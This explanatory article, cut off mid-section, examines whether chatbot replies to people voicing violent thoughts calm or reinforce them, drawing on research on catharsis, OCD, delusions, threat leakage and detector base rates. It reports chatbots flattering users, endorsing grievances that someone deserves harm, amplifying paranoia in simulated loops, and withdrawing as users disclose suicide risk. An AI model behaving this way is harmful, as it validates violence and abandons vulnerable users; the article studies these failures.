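# Does talking to an AI about violent thoughts defuse them or reinforce them?

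## What violent ideation is and why a chatbot's reply might matter

Violent ideation means thoughts, fantasies, wishes or plans of hurting other people, whether or not the person intends to act. It is common, and few people who experience it go on to hurt anyone. Some tell a friend or therapist about their thoughts, some write them down, and some now type them into a chatbot, a program that uses a large language model to hold a conversation in text. Researchers do not yet know whether the chatbot's reply changes the chance of violence. They have a good deal of evidence on related questions, such as what calms angry people, what happens when a listener takes their side, and what chatbots have actually written to people with violent thoughts.

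Suppose a man who lost his job in the spring writes to a chatbot late at night. He says he keeps imagining hurting his former boss, and that the boss would deserve it.

The chatbot could agree with the man that his boss treated him like dirt and has it coming. He may feel better because he is less alone in his anger, but he also comes away with what looks like a second opinion that his boss deserves to be hurt.

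The chatbot could refuse, saying it can't discuss violence and giving the number of a crisis service. That wouldn't add to his grievance, but it may well end the only conversation he was going to have about these thoughts, and no one would learn whether he intends to act on them.

Or the chatbot could acknowledge his feelings and then question the conclusion he draws from them. It might write, "Losing a job like that is humiliating, and it makes sense that you are furious. Do you think you might act on these thoughts? What would your life look like a year later if you did?" That could make him pause. It could also irritate him, or he could accept the sympathy and ignore the questions.

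Telling the man that his boss has it coming is *endorsement*, which means agreeing with a person's judgment of others or with what they want to do. Telling him that his fury makes sense is *acknowledgment*, which means recognizing what a person feels without judging whether their conclusion is right. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its analysis of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, with one code for chatbot messages that acknowledge the emotions behind a violent impulse and another for messages that facilitate violence. The two are harder to separate in a live conversation, where a reply can easily move from "anyone would be furious" to "anyone would want to hurt him".

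*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of truth or the user's interests. Unlike endorsement, which can occur in a single reply, sycophancy is a pattern over many replies, and it is hard to measure. Moore and colleagues counted six kinds of message as sycophantic, including the reflective summary, in which the chatbot restates what the user has just written. Reflective summaries made up 36.3% of all chatbot messages in their logs. Counselors routinely restate what their clients tell them, so a high sycophancy count does not measure how often a chatbot endorsed anything harmful.

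*Engagement optimization* means designing or training a product to increase how often, how long or how eagerly people use it. It can produce sycophancy, since people tend to return to a program that agrees with them. But a model can also be sycophantic without any engagement target. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often deny optimizing for time spent.

Researchers define violent ideation differently. Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, include thoughts of humiliating someone as well as thoughts of killing or injuring them. They note that the typical scenario is a response to a threat or humiliation, much like the fired man's. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a study of a questionnaire on such thoughts, excludes threats and plans. The HCR-20, a checklist clinicians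 use to assess the risk of violence, groups plans and urges with fantasies in a single item. This broader definition suits anyone designing a chatbot's replies, because a message like the fired man's doesn't show whether he is describing a fantasy, an urge or a plan, or making a threat.

Estimates of how common violent thoughts are depend heavily on which thoughts are counted and over what period. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation* cites one study in which 68% of US undergraduates recalled at least one homicidal thought in their lives, and another in which 36% of young people in Switzerland had at some point thought of taking violent revenge. Rates are far lower in surveys that cover only recent months.

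### Relief or rehearsal

The older of two rival predictions is the *catharsis hypothesis*, the claim that expressing anger or aggression discharges it and so makes later aggression less likely. If it is right, telling the chatbot everything makes the man less dangerous, and refusal is the worst reply because it stops him before he has finished.

On the rival view, talking about violence rehearses it and makes it seem permissible. The man can rehearse alone, and each time he runs through the scene, it comes to mind more easily the next time someone provokes him. For the act to seem permissible, someone else has to agree with him, or appear to. A chatbot that agrees could therefore have both effects, whereas a diary could only help him rehearse.

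Some evidence supports the idea that imagining violence can act as rehearsal for it. Eisner and colleagues cite studies in which people who mentally rehearsed violent encounters were more likely to behave violently. This held in general samples, among psychiatric inpatients and among convicted offenders. But the association doesn't establish that rehearsal causes violence. In the paper's own data, from Zurich schoolchildren followed from age 7, more aggressive children reported more violent ideation at ages 17 to 24 (the standardized coefficient was 0.49 for boys and 0.27 for girls, where 0 means no relation). A long-standing aggressive trait could therefore produce both the imagining and the violence, with the rehearsal itself adding little.

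Each prediction might also be right about a different kind of talk. Moore and colleagues cite clinical work in which patients benefited from talking about thoughts of harming others, but warn that dwelling explicitly on the fantasy may not help and could make matters worse. If so, a designer should worry more about what the man says than whether he talks. He might discuss his humiliation and what he could do about his life, or he might go over the scene with the boss again and again. The section on responding to anger covers psychologists' experiments testing the catharsis hypothesis.

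### Feeling, belief, intention and act

A claim that some reply "reduces aggression" can refer to any of four outcomes:

- how angry a person feels
- what they believe, for instance that the boss deserves to suffer
- what they intend
- what they do

These can move in opposite directions. After the agreeing reply, the man may feel calmer but be surer than before that his boss deserves to be hurt. In a survey about mood, the conversation would count as a success. A US poll finding has the same limit because it concerns only feelings. Half of the people who use chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions said that the conversations make them feel better when they are stressed or angry, according to *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026), a South Korean news report.

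Far more people have violent thoughts than act on them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, surveyed 5,726 Chinese students aged 12 to 18. For the previous six months, 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% a plan, 1.3% preparation and 0.6% an attempt, or about sixteen reports of the thought for every report of an attempt. The answers were self-reported, so some may be bravado, and a single survey cannot show which students would later go further.

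The same survey suggests that a factor associated with violent thoughts may not be equally associated with violent acts. Compared with other students, those who bullied others online had 2.6 times the odds of reporting murderous thoughts, but almost 26 times the odds of reporting an attempt. The second figure is based on few cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54. Even at the low end, the gap is a reason not to judge a chatbot's effect on violence from its effect on thoughts. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, a paper on how harmful ideas do or do not become actions, calls the link between aggressive ideation and aggressive behavior tenuous and notes that revenge fantasies are far more common than revenge.

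Most of the available evidence concerns feelings and beliefs. Researchers can make volunteers mildly angry and ask how they feel ten minutes later, but they cannot ethically try to make anyone violent, and violence is too rare for ordinary studies to detect. If 0.6% of people would attempt violence over six months and a badly designed chatbot raised this to 0.9%, a trial would need, by a standard calculation, roughly 13,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chatbot designers therefore usually have to infer effects on intention and action from effects on anger and belief, which is the weakest step in the argument.

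### How a chatbot differs from a diary, a friend, a therapist and a forum

The man could have taken his thoughts elsewhere. The table sets out roughly what he would have met.

| | When he can reach it | Likely response | Stake in what happens | Who else may find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Any time | None | None | Usually nobody |
| Friend | When awake and willing | Sympathy, alarm or argument | Has to live with the result, and may know the boss | Family, other friends, the police |
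| Therapist | By appointment | Trained questions | Professional and often legal duties | In some places, the police or the person at risk |
| Forum | Any time, with a wait for replies | Depends on the crowd, and may be agreement from many people at once | Little, beyond standing in the group | Anyone who reads it |
| Chatbot | Any time, at once | Fluent, with a lean towards agreement | None for the program, though the company has legal and commercial risks | Often nobody |

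A diary is as private as a chatbot, and a forum can be as agreeable, but neither combines privacy and agreement with an instant, personal reply. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), a group of psychiatrists and AI researchers, compare chatbots with human conversation partners in *Technological folie à deux*. They write that chatbots are liable to abandon a position too readily when a user objects, and may fail to push back when a user crosses a social boundary. A user who dislikes a chatbot's responses can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. He also doesn't risk rejection or have to consider the other party's needs. A friend who hears about the boss night after night will eventually tell the man to stop, or tell someone else, while the chatbot will stay just as available.

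Chatbots lean towards agreement partly because of *preference training*, which adjusts a model towards the replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. Dohnány and colleagues argue that raters, like everyone, favor what confirms their beliefs, so a model can learn to validate users. They also describe a loop in which the chatbot affirms a user's belief, the user returns with the belief strengthened, and the chatbot bases its next reply on text that includes the whole exchange.

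To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated over 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with more or less paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six assigned manners, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, and the researchers instructed some of the chatbots to be paranoid, so the result shows how this model adapts to its partner. It doesn't show whether a real person's beliefs would shift in the same way. The outcome was again belief, not violence, although the researchers mention media reports of attempted homicide in which chatbot use appeared to play a part.

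Two of the chatbot's differences from a human listener can work in its favor. A man who fears a friend's reaction may tell a chatbot what he would tell nobody else, and once he has put the thought into words, a good reply can at least address it. The conversation also does not always stay private. In August 2025, according to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI described changes to ChatGPT that included passing conversations to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm.

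### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of chatbot use vary with the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

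In May, a survey from Elon University in North Carolina asked a broader question, covering social as well as emotional uses, but counted only adults who use the internet. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% used chatbots in these ways. Of those users, 39% had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, and the same share agreed that AI understands them better than most people do. This suggests that about one in ten American adults online (39% of 27%) has told a chatbot something they would not tell other people. One participant, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), found it easier to ask questions "without feeling judged".

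Younger people rely on AI even more. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people worldwide, 33% of whom said they had an AI companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have had human friends. In South Korea, 김 reports, 70% of 1,110 young job seekers had told generative AI about their worries, and 76% of those had acted on its advice. When asked where they turn first with a problem, 26% named AI and 4% named a professional counselor. Job seekers don't represent young people in general, but the figure for acting on advice is one of the few in this area that concerns behavior.

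None of these figures measures how many people talk to chatbots about hurting someone. Chatbot use is harder to study than social media because the conversations are private, as Newsday noted in its report on the Elon poll. The companies that hold the logs are in the best position to count these people.

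## Working out what a person who voices violent thoughts means

The fired man's message could come from men in very different situations. One has had a bad night and will forget the thought within days. Another is horrified that he had the thought. A third has started choosing a day to act on it. A reply that suits the first man could harm the second and would fail to address the third man's planning. A designer therefore has to decide how the chatbot should tell them apart and what it should ask when the message is ambiguous.

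The table lists the main cases. The signs in the second column are inferences from clinical and survey research. They are only a starting point, because people with quite different thoughts can type the same sentence.

| Case | How it tends to read | Reply that helps | Reply that harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing fantasy | Brief, exaggerated, often half a joke | Ordinary talk about what happened | Alarm, or a crisis script |
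| Unwanted intrusive thought | Fear or disgust at the thought, and repeated requests for certainty | Explaining once that such thoughts are common, and suggesting treatment | Alarm, or reassurance on demand |
| Anger after a provocation | A recent event, a particular person, strong language | Acknowledging the anger, then asking about the event | Agreeing that the other person deserves it |
| Revenge rumination | The same grievance and the same scene over days or weeks | Moving from the scene to what the person could do about their life | Asking for more of the scene |
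| Ideological grievance | A whole group to blame, with violence as duty or self-defense | Asking what lies behind the belief, and questioning the justification | Agreement, or contempt |
| Delusion | Certainty about an implausible threat, such as poisoning by neighbors | Acknowledging the fear without confirming the threat, and encouraging contact with a doctor or someone trusted | Confirming the threat |
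| Fiction | Characters, a plot, requests about style | Treating it as writing | Treating it as a confession |
| Planning | Times, places, practical steps, farewells | Asking directly about intent, and involving people who can help | Practical help, or a change of subject |

The cases overlap. A man can brood over a real humiliation and also hold a delusion about who arranged it, and a short story can express its writer's grievance. When a message fits two rows, asking the person what happened and whether they want to act on the thought will often distinguish between them better than reading the first message more closely.

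### Passing fantasies, anger and rumination

Fleeting thoughts of killing someone are so common that they are weak evidence about the person who has them. Iowa State University's *Offenders' deadly thoughts may hold answer to reducing crime* reports that Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets, whose 1993 survey is the source of the 68% figure for US undergraduates, found such thoughts in as many as 79% of men and 66% of women.

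Those figures cover a lifetime, while those from the Zurich youth cohort, known as z-proso, cover the past month. *The association of polyvictimization with violent ideations in late adolescence* (Eisner, Averdijk and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13% of the cohort's 17-year-olds had thought of killing someone they knew. The 36% of young people in Switzerland who had thought of violent revenge come from the same survey, so that figure also covers only the past month. The share who reported none of the twelve kinds of violent thought on the questionnaire rose from 40% at age 17 to about 60% at age 20.

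In their later study of the same cohort, Eisner and colleagues found that violent thoughts declined further among the men by age 24 and stayed level among the women. Participants who had more violent thoughts than their peers in one survey also tended to have more in the next (standardized coefficients of about 0.5). So the typical teenager with violent thoughts will have fewer of them in a few years, but a minority will go on having them.

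Such thoughts usually start with another person, as the fired man's did. In *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, Crabb found the same pattern among undergraduates. In Zurich, young people whom others had hurt in more ways over the past year, from taunts to assault, were more likely to have violent thoughts, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier aggression. In their model, a 17-year-old boy with no such experiences had a 56% chance of having had at least one violent thought in the past month, and a boy hurt in ten ways had a 97% chance. Other misfortunes, such as a failed exam or an illness in the family, had no clear link to violent thoughts at 17 and a small one at 20.

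The Zurich study is observational, and a boy who thinks about fighting may also get into more fights. It still gives designers a reason to have the chatbot ask what happened. Some people who say they want to hurt someone will be talking about a person who is hurting them, and they may need help with that more urgently than with their anger.

*Rumination* means repeatedly returning to a provocation, the anger it caused or the wish for revenge. It is rarely visible in a single message. If the fired man describes the same scene with his boss for the twentieth night, the repetition is the sign, and a chatbot with no record of earlier conversations can't detect it. What a person says about the violence can also change. Matt DeLisi, a sociologist who studies criminal offenders, told Iowa State University that homicidal thoughts become a problem when people progress to contemplating situations in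 which killing would be appropriate. In a chat, that might mean moving from "I could have killed him" to listing reasons why it would be fair.

### Unwanted thoughts of harm

Some people have violent thoughts that they do not want and find appalling. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), such thoughts recur, and the person tries to get rid of the anxiety through rituals such as checking, avoiding people or asking others, "Am I dangerous?" One patient interviewed for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* described a "sick anxiety" and thinking of punching a pregnant woman when they saw her.

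Out of context, that sentence looks like a threat, and health workers can misread it too. British treatment guidelines, quoted in OCD-UK's *Risk Assessment in OCD*, warn that aggressive thoughts are common in OCD and "often misinterpreted as indicating risk". Veale, Freeston and colleagues (2009), in *Risk assessment and management in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, write that patients may face lengthy or inappropriate risk assessments as a result. In *Understanding Harm OCD*, a thesis that tested professionals and students, participants recognized OCD in 97% of cases when it concerned contamination and in 76% when it concerned harm. They also thought the characters with harm-related OCD were more likely to hurt someone. Language models learn from text written by people who make the same error.

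Alarm harms these patients because it reinforces their fears about their own thoughts, which appear to drive the disorder. *Metacognitive Belief Profiles Across OCD Symptom Dimensions*, a 2026 review, finds the data most consistent with the view that an intrusive thought becomes a clinical problem when the person judges it to be dangerous, uncontrollable or likely to cause harm. Many patients also believe that thinking about an act makes it more likely, or is nearly as bad as doing it. If a mother tells a chatbot she is frightened by a thought of hurting her baby, and it responds with a warning and an emergency number, it confirms her worst interpretation of the thought. Most of the studies in the review measured beliefs and symptoms at the same time, so they don't show which comes first.

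Reassurance seems like the obvious alternative, and it makes things worse by a slower route. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* describes the steps:

1. The thought makes the person anxious, and they ask someone whether they are dangerous.
2. The answer lowers their anxiety and passes some of the responsibility for preventing harm to whoever gave it.
3. The relief wears off and the doubt returns.
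4. Because they asked, they never find out that nothing would have happened if they hadn't, so the fear survives and they ask again.

A chatbot can answer the same question ninety times in an evening. Each answer may be accurate and kind, and the user would probably rate it highly, but together the answers reinforce the disorder.

In a better reply, the chatbot says once that many people have thoughts like this, that having one differs from wanting to act on it, and that effective treatment exists. When the person asks again, the chatbot can point out the repetition, decline to give another verdict and encourage them to leave the doubt unresolved. This follows the logic of exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment in which patients face the feared thought without performing the ritual.

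Distress at a violent thought is a good sign that the thought is intrusive, but it isn't proof. A man who is frightened of losing his temper because he has already hit his partner is describing a real danger. A chatbot can reasonably ask a user once whether they have ever acted on the thought and whether any part of them wants to. If it asks every time, the questions become the kind of risk assessment that Veale and colleagues criticize.

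### Delusions

A delusion is a false belief that persists despite evidence against it. Delusions are one of the main symptoms of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Someone who is certain that his neighbors are poisoning him may talk of hurting them in self-defense. Delusions are a weak guide to who becomes violent, even though such a message is frightening to read.

The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed 1,136 patients for a year after they left psychiatric hospitals in the United States. *Violence and Delusions* reports from its data that patients with delusions, including those who believed that others were threatening or controlling them, had no higher risk of violence than patients without delusions. Psychosis immediately preceded 12% of violent incidents among former inpatients, according to Psychiatric News' *Psychosis Seldom Leads to Violent Acts*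 (2015).

Lagerberg, Lambe and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of risk factors for violence in psychosis*, pooled 47 studies that followed patients over time. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no association:

| Factor in people with psychosis | Odds ratio for violence | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Recent violent victimization | 5.81 | 3.45 to 9.78 |
| Criminal history | 3.50 | 2.37 to 5.16 |
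| Substance misuse | 2.36 | 1.99 to 2.80 |
| Delusions, hallucinations and related symptoms overall | 1.12 | 0.45 to 2.82 |
| Antipsychotic medication | 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.96 |

Paranoia alone had an odds ratio of about 3, but this estimate came from only two samples and its range included no effect. Some delusions may therefore still matter. Based on the review, designers have more reason to make a chatbot ask about past violence, drinking and recent assaults than about the details of the delusion, and to have it encourage the person to stay in treatment. A chatbot can rarely tell from a conversation whether a belief is a delusion or an unusual truth, since some people really do have threatening neighbors. Acknowledging the fear works in either case, because the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether the threat is real.

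### How well violent thoughts predict violence

People who report violent thoughts are more likely to be violent later. In 2000, Thomas Grisso and colleagues found that the MacArthur patients who reported violent thoughts while in hospital were more likely than the rest to act violently in the 20 weeks after they left. But Grisso's team also found, as Eisner, Averdijk and colleagues note, that 14% of adults in the community had thought about physically hurting someone in the previous two months.

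In a later study, violent ideation was strongly associated with violence but predicted it poorly. Columbia University Medical Center reports that researchers spent two years following 200 people at high risk of developing psychosis. At the start, 56 reported violent ideation. Eight of the 200 committed violence during the follow-up. Those with violent ideation had about 14 times the risk of the others, after adjustment for dozens of other characteristics. But because only eight participants were violent, at least 48 of the 56 with violent ideation (86%) were not. With so few violent participants, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 14. Staff also intervened with ten participants whose thoughts had turned into plans, and may have prevented some violence that would otherwise have been counted.

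The same researchers found that participants attacked entirely different people from those they had imagined attacking. If that holds more widely, a chatbot that asks only about the boss would overlook the people the fired man lives with.

Studies of offenders are more alarming. DeLisi's team found that offenders with homicidal thoughts were more likely than other offenders to commit a range of serious crimes, and Eisner and colleagues cite research that often finds a persistent preoccupation with grievance and revenge in murderers, terrorists and school shooters. But everyone in those samples had already committed a crime, so the studies cannot show how many people with the same thoughts never commit one.

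### Leakage and other warning signs

Threat assessors judge whether a particular person is moving towards an attack by what that person does and says, since no profile of a typical attacker has proved reliable. Many of them use a model called the Path to Intended Violence. Its stages are grievance, violent ideation, research and planning, preparation, testing access to the target, and the attack. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) applies the model to US cases. People can skip stages, move back or stop at any point. Most people who tell a chatbot about violent thoughts are at one of the first two stages, where someone on the path looks the same as someone who is just angry.

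*Leakage* is when an attacker tells a third party beforehand that they intend to do harm. The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021), which used public records on 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had leaked their intent, including 12 of the 13 who attacked schools for children and teenagers.

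Schildkraut and colleagues report a leakage rate of 85.7%, but only among the 171 attacks, out of 370, in which records showed warning behaviors or communications. That selection nearly guaranteed a high rate, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict the other study's. If none of the excluded attackers leaked, the rate across all 370 attacks would be about 40%. Both studies depend on surviving records and will have missed remarks that nobody reported.

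Leakage is often vague. In Peterson and colleagues' data, 35 of the 79 people who leaked had threatened the kind of attack they later carried out, while the other 44 had spoken of violence in general terms. A filter for specific threats would have missed more than half of them.

Peterson and colleagues also tested two explanations of why attackers tell people about their plans beforehand, which is called leakage. If they want fame, those who leak should be more likely to have an interest in past attacks and a showy plan. If they want help, those who leak should be more likely to show despair. The evidence fit the second explanation better. Of those who had been suicidal before the attack, 66% leaked, compared with 32% of those with no sign of suicidality, and people who had been in counseling had seven times the odds of leaking. The researchers conclude that leakage may be a cry for help.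 The data can't establish motive, and people in counseling may have had more people to tell. Still, the overlap with suicidality is a good reason for designers to have a chatbot ask about suicidal thoughts when someone talks about killing others.

Telling a chatbot about violent thoughts fits the definition of leakage only loosely. Leakage matters to threat assessors because the third party who hears it can act on it. Friends, parents and coworkers most often noticed leakage by the attackers whom Schildkraut and colleagues studied, and at least one observer reported it in 38% of cases. A person who would once have told a friend may now tell only a chatbot.

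Besides leakage, threat assessors look for combinations of warning signs. The attackers in the 2026 study had shown an average of 6.6 concerning behaviors, most often anger (74%), a stated desire to kill (61%), suicidal thoughts (55%) and isolation (52%). The study had no comparison group of people who showed these behaviors but harmed nobody, and anger and isolation are common. Movement along the path to violence is a stronger sign. In a conversation, the person might go from describing feelings to discussing when and where they would act, mention practical steps they have already taken, or make final goodbyes. There may be time to respond, because where researchers could date the start of planning, it began an average of ten months before the attack, although some attackers planned and acted on the same day.

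### What a detector's flag is worth

Nearly half of attackers told someone, but a designer cannot infer from this how many people who say such things will attack. That depends on the base rate, the share of future attackers among everyone who voices violent thoughts. Nobody knows this share for chatbot users, so the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people who voice violent thoughts will attack. Suppose also that a company builds a very good detector, with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of future attackers) and 99% specificity (it leaves 99% of everyone else alone). Among 10 million such people:

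- 100 will attack, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,999,900 will not, and the detector flags 1% of them, or 99,999.
- Of the 100,089 flagged people, 90 will attack, which is about 1 in 1,100.

Most of the detector's errors are harmless people it flags, so catching more attackers hardly helps. Even if it caught every attacker, only 1 in 1,000 flagged people would be one, compared with 1 in 1,100 now. Raising its specificity, the share of harmless people it correctly clears, from 99% to 99.9% would instead improve the rate from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 112.

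Signs of planning change the result far more, because they pick out a group with a higher base rate. Suppose that 60 of the 100 future attackers reveal some planning in their messages, and that 5,940 harmless people write something that looks similar. Of these 6,000 people, one in 100 will attack.

| | Everyone who voices violent thoughts | Only those who show signs of planning |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 10,000,000 | 6,000 |
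| Future attackers among them | 100 | 60 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 54 |
| False flags | 99,999 | 59 |
| Chance that a flagged person will attack | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 2 |
| Future attackers missed, out of 100 | 10 | 46 |

As the second column shows, waiting for signs of planning would let the company avoid almost 100,000 false flags, but it would miss 36 more attackers. The share of attackers who reveal planning may also be lower than the assumed 60%. Schildkraut and colleagues found evidence of research or planning for 57% of the attackers they studied, even though they had access to police files and journals and had selected cases with warning signs.

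The figures in the second column also hold only if the detector works as well within the smaller group as in the larger one. If the detector mostly responds to talk of planning, it will flag nearly everyone in a group defined by such talk, and the chance that a flag is right will fall back towards 1 in 100.

How accurate a flag must be depends on the response to it. A flag that is right 1 time in 1,100 could hardly justify a report to the police, but it can justify asking the person, calmly and directly, whether they mean to act, since the question does most people little harm.

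## Deciding whether to keep talking, refuse, end the chat or bring in other people

When the fired man writes that he keeps imagining hurting his boss, a designer can have the chatbot keep talking to him, refuse to discuss the subject, end the chat, or bring in someone else, such as a friend, a crisis counselor or the police. Designers can also combine these responses, for example by having the chatbot refuse to help with a plan but still ask the man how he has been since he lost his job.

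| Option | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | He may calm down, say whether he means to act, or accept help | He may rehearse the violence, and the chatbot may drift into agreement |
| Refuse the subject | The chatbot can't endorse or assist | Nobody learns what he intends |
| End the chat | It stops a long rehearsal | He may feel rejected, or carry on with a less careful program |
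| Bring in other people | They can visit him, help him or stop an attack | Most people flagged are harmless, and fear of being reported may keep others silent |

### Whether asking about suicide causes it

Keeping the man talking would be a poor choice if asking him directly about violence made violence more likely. Researchers have barely studied whether it does, but they have studied the same worry about suicide for decades. In a survey of 103 family doctors in England, a third believed that asking about suicidal behavior could cause thoughts of self-harm.

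*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them. In the largest comparison, 1,172 high-school students took a survey with questions about suicide and 1,170 took one without them. Two days later, those asked about suicide were, if anything, less distressed.

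Some people feel worse after being asked about suicide. In one study, 63 women with borderline personality disorder who had previously attempted suicide rated their suicidality before and after each assessment. Ratings rose in 16.4% of the 764 sessions and fell in 17.5%, which looks more like ordinary fluctuation than harm from the questions.

Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts. The evidence for this is weaker, because participants in several of the studies received much more than a question about suicide. In one study they received telephone counseling, for example, and in another they took part in a school program on suicide prevention, so the benefits may have come from this help rather than from being asked.

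Later reviews have found no detectable harm from asking about suicide. DeCou and Schumann's *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled the results of 13 articles and found no significant harmful effect. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, by Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, pooled 18 studies and found small reductions in suicidal thoughts after exposure to suicide-related content. The reviews cover much of the same research, so they don't independently confirm each other.

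Asking repeatedly may have different effects from asking once. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* reports interviews with people who had answered repeated surveys about their suicidal thoughts in daily life. Some said the surveys helped them put the thoughts in perspective, while others said the thoughts became more frequent or more intense. None said the surveys had affected their plans or behavior. This research gives less support for a chatbot asking about intent at every turn than for it asking once, then again only if something changes.

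### Whether the finding carries over to violence

The fired man has more reason than a suicidal person to lie when asked whether he has a plan, or to hear the question as an accusation. If he admits to one, he can expect suspicion and perhaps a visit from the police, while a suicidal person can usually expect concern. Someone who is ashamed of a suicidal thought may also be relieved to say it aloud, whereas a man who feels that his anger is righteous may enjoy going over it again.

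The closest direct evidence comes from a psychiatric ward. In *Evaluating potential iatrogenic effects of a suicide-focused research protocol*, Schatten, Allen and colleagues interviewed inpatients at length about suicide and gave them laboratory tasks with suicide-related material. On a six-item check given before and after the session, distress, suicidal intent and urges to harm oneself or others fell. But the session was about suicide, and the patients were in a hospital with staff nearby. The study also compared patients only with themselves, so the drop may partly reflect relief that a demanding session was over.

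In *Children's and adolescents' perspectives on routine inquiry about violence*, 77 adolescents in outpatient care described how they felt when staff asked whether they had subjected someone else to violence. Forty-one felt good about it, 30 felt neither good nor bad, and one felt bad (five didn't answer). All 72 who answered a question about honesty said they could tell the truth. This suggests that a calm, routine question doesn't offend most people. The question concerned past acts, though, and the study didn't measure later violence.

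Moore and colleagues write that patients can benefit from talking about thoughts of harming others, but they cite only one source, a 2008 theory paper by Frank Gardner and Zella Moore called *Understanding clinical anger and violence*. Gardner and Zella Moore propose that some people learn early in life to treat anger as dangerous, and later use hostile rumination and physical aggression to escape the feeling. If they are right, the fired man would do better to talk about his anger and humiliation than to replay the scene with his boss. The paper does not test whether talking about these feelings makes anyone less violent.

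The evidence therefore supports a short, direct question about intent much better than a long exploration of the fantasy. "Do you think you might act on this?" closely resembles the questions researchers have studied, unlike "What would you do to him?", which also prompts the man to rehearse the violence.

### Refusal and the fear that a suppressed thought returns stronger

A common objection to refusing is that pushing a thought away makes it come back. If so, a chatbot that won't discuss the boss could leave the man more preoccupied with him.

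The objection rests largely on the "white bear" experiments. Participants spend a few minutes trying not to think of a white bear and are then allowed to think about anything. In many of these experiments, they then thought about the bear more often than people who had never tried to avoid it, an effect called *rebound*.

Niczyporuk (2025) reviews this work in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* and finds the rebound doubtful. Three meta-analyses found a small to medium rebound, but between 18% and 46% of the results they covered ran in the opposite direction. In the most recent one, the rebound was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for a bias in small studies. Suppression did work while people were attempting it, unless they were also doing another demanding task.

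Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested suppression on thoughts that mattered to people. The experiment had four steps:

1. During the pandemic, 120 adults from 16 countries listed future events that they feared, along with neutral and hopeful ones, and gave each a cue word.
2. The researchers randomly assigned 61 of them to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events.
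3. Over three days of online training, participants saw each cue for four seconds at a time and stopped themselves from imagining the event, 36 times per event.
4. The researchers tested memory, feelings and mental health straight after the training and again three months later.

The suppressed fears didn't rebound. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears reported that those fears had become more vivid, but five reported the same about fears they had left alone. Participants felt less anxious and less depressed after the training, and the benefit for depression remained at three months. The extra forgetting caused by suppression had faded by then, but the suppressed fears were still less vivid than at the start.

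These participants wanted to be rid of their fears and practiced a specific skill. A man who wants revenge may not want to stop imagining it, and a refusal doesn't teach him how to stop. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* is slightly more relevant to him. In that study, people who used more strategies to control their thoughts rehearsed aggressive scenes less often, once the researchers accounted for other predictors. This is a correlation, and people with weaker urges may find them easier to control.

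Rebound is therefore a weak argument against refusing or changing the subject. A better argument against refusing is that nobody learns what the man intends. Silence isn't a reliable sign of safety. Howells, in *Anger, over-control and serious violent offending*, points to clinical accounts in which inhibited or unexpressed anger came before some forms of extreme violence.

The most defensible refusal is for the chatbot to withhold only instructions, targets and tactics, say so plainly, and stay available to talk about what happened.

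### A chatbot that sounded kind and withdrew

A chatbot can also stop engaging without refusing anything. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a study that the university, which trains therapists, ran with UL Research Institutes. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, in the participants' own words. The participants rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released that April.

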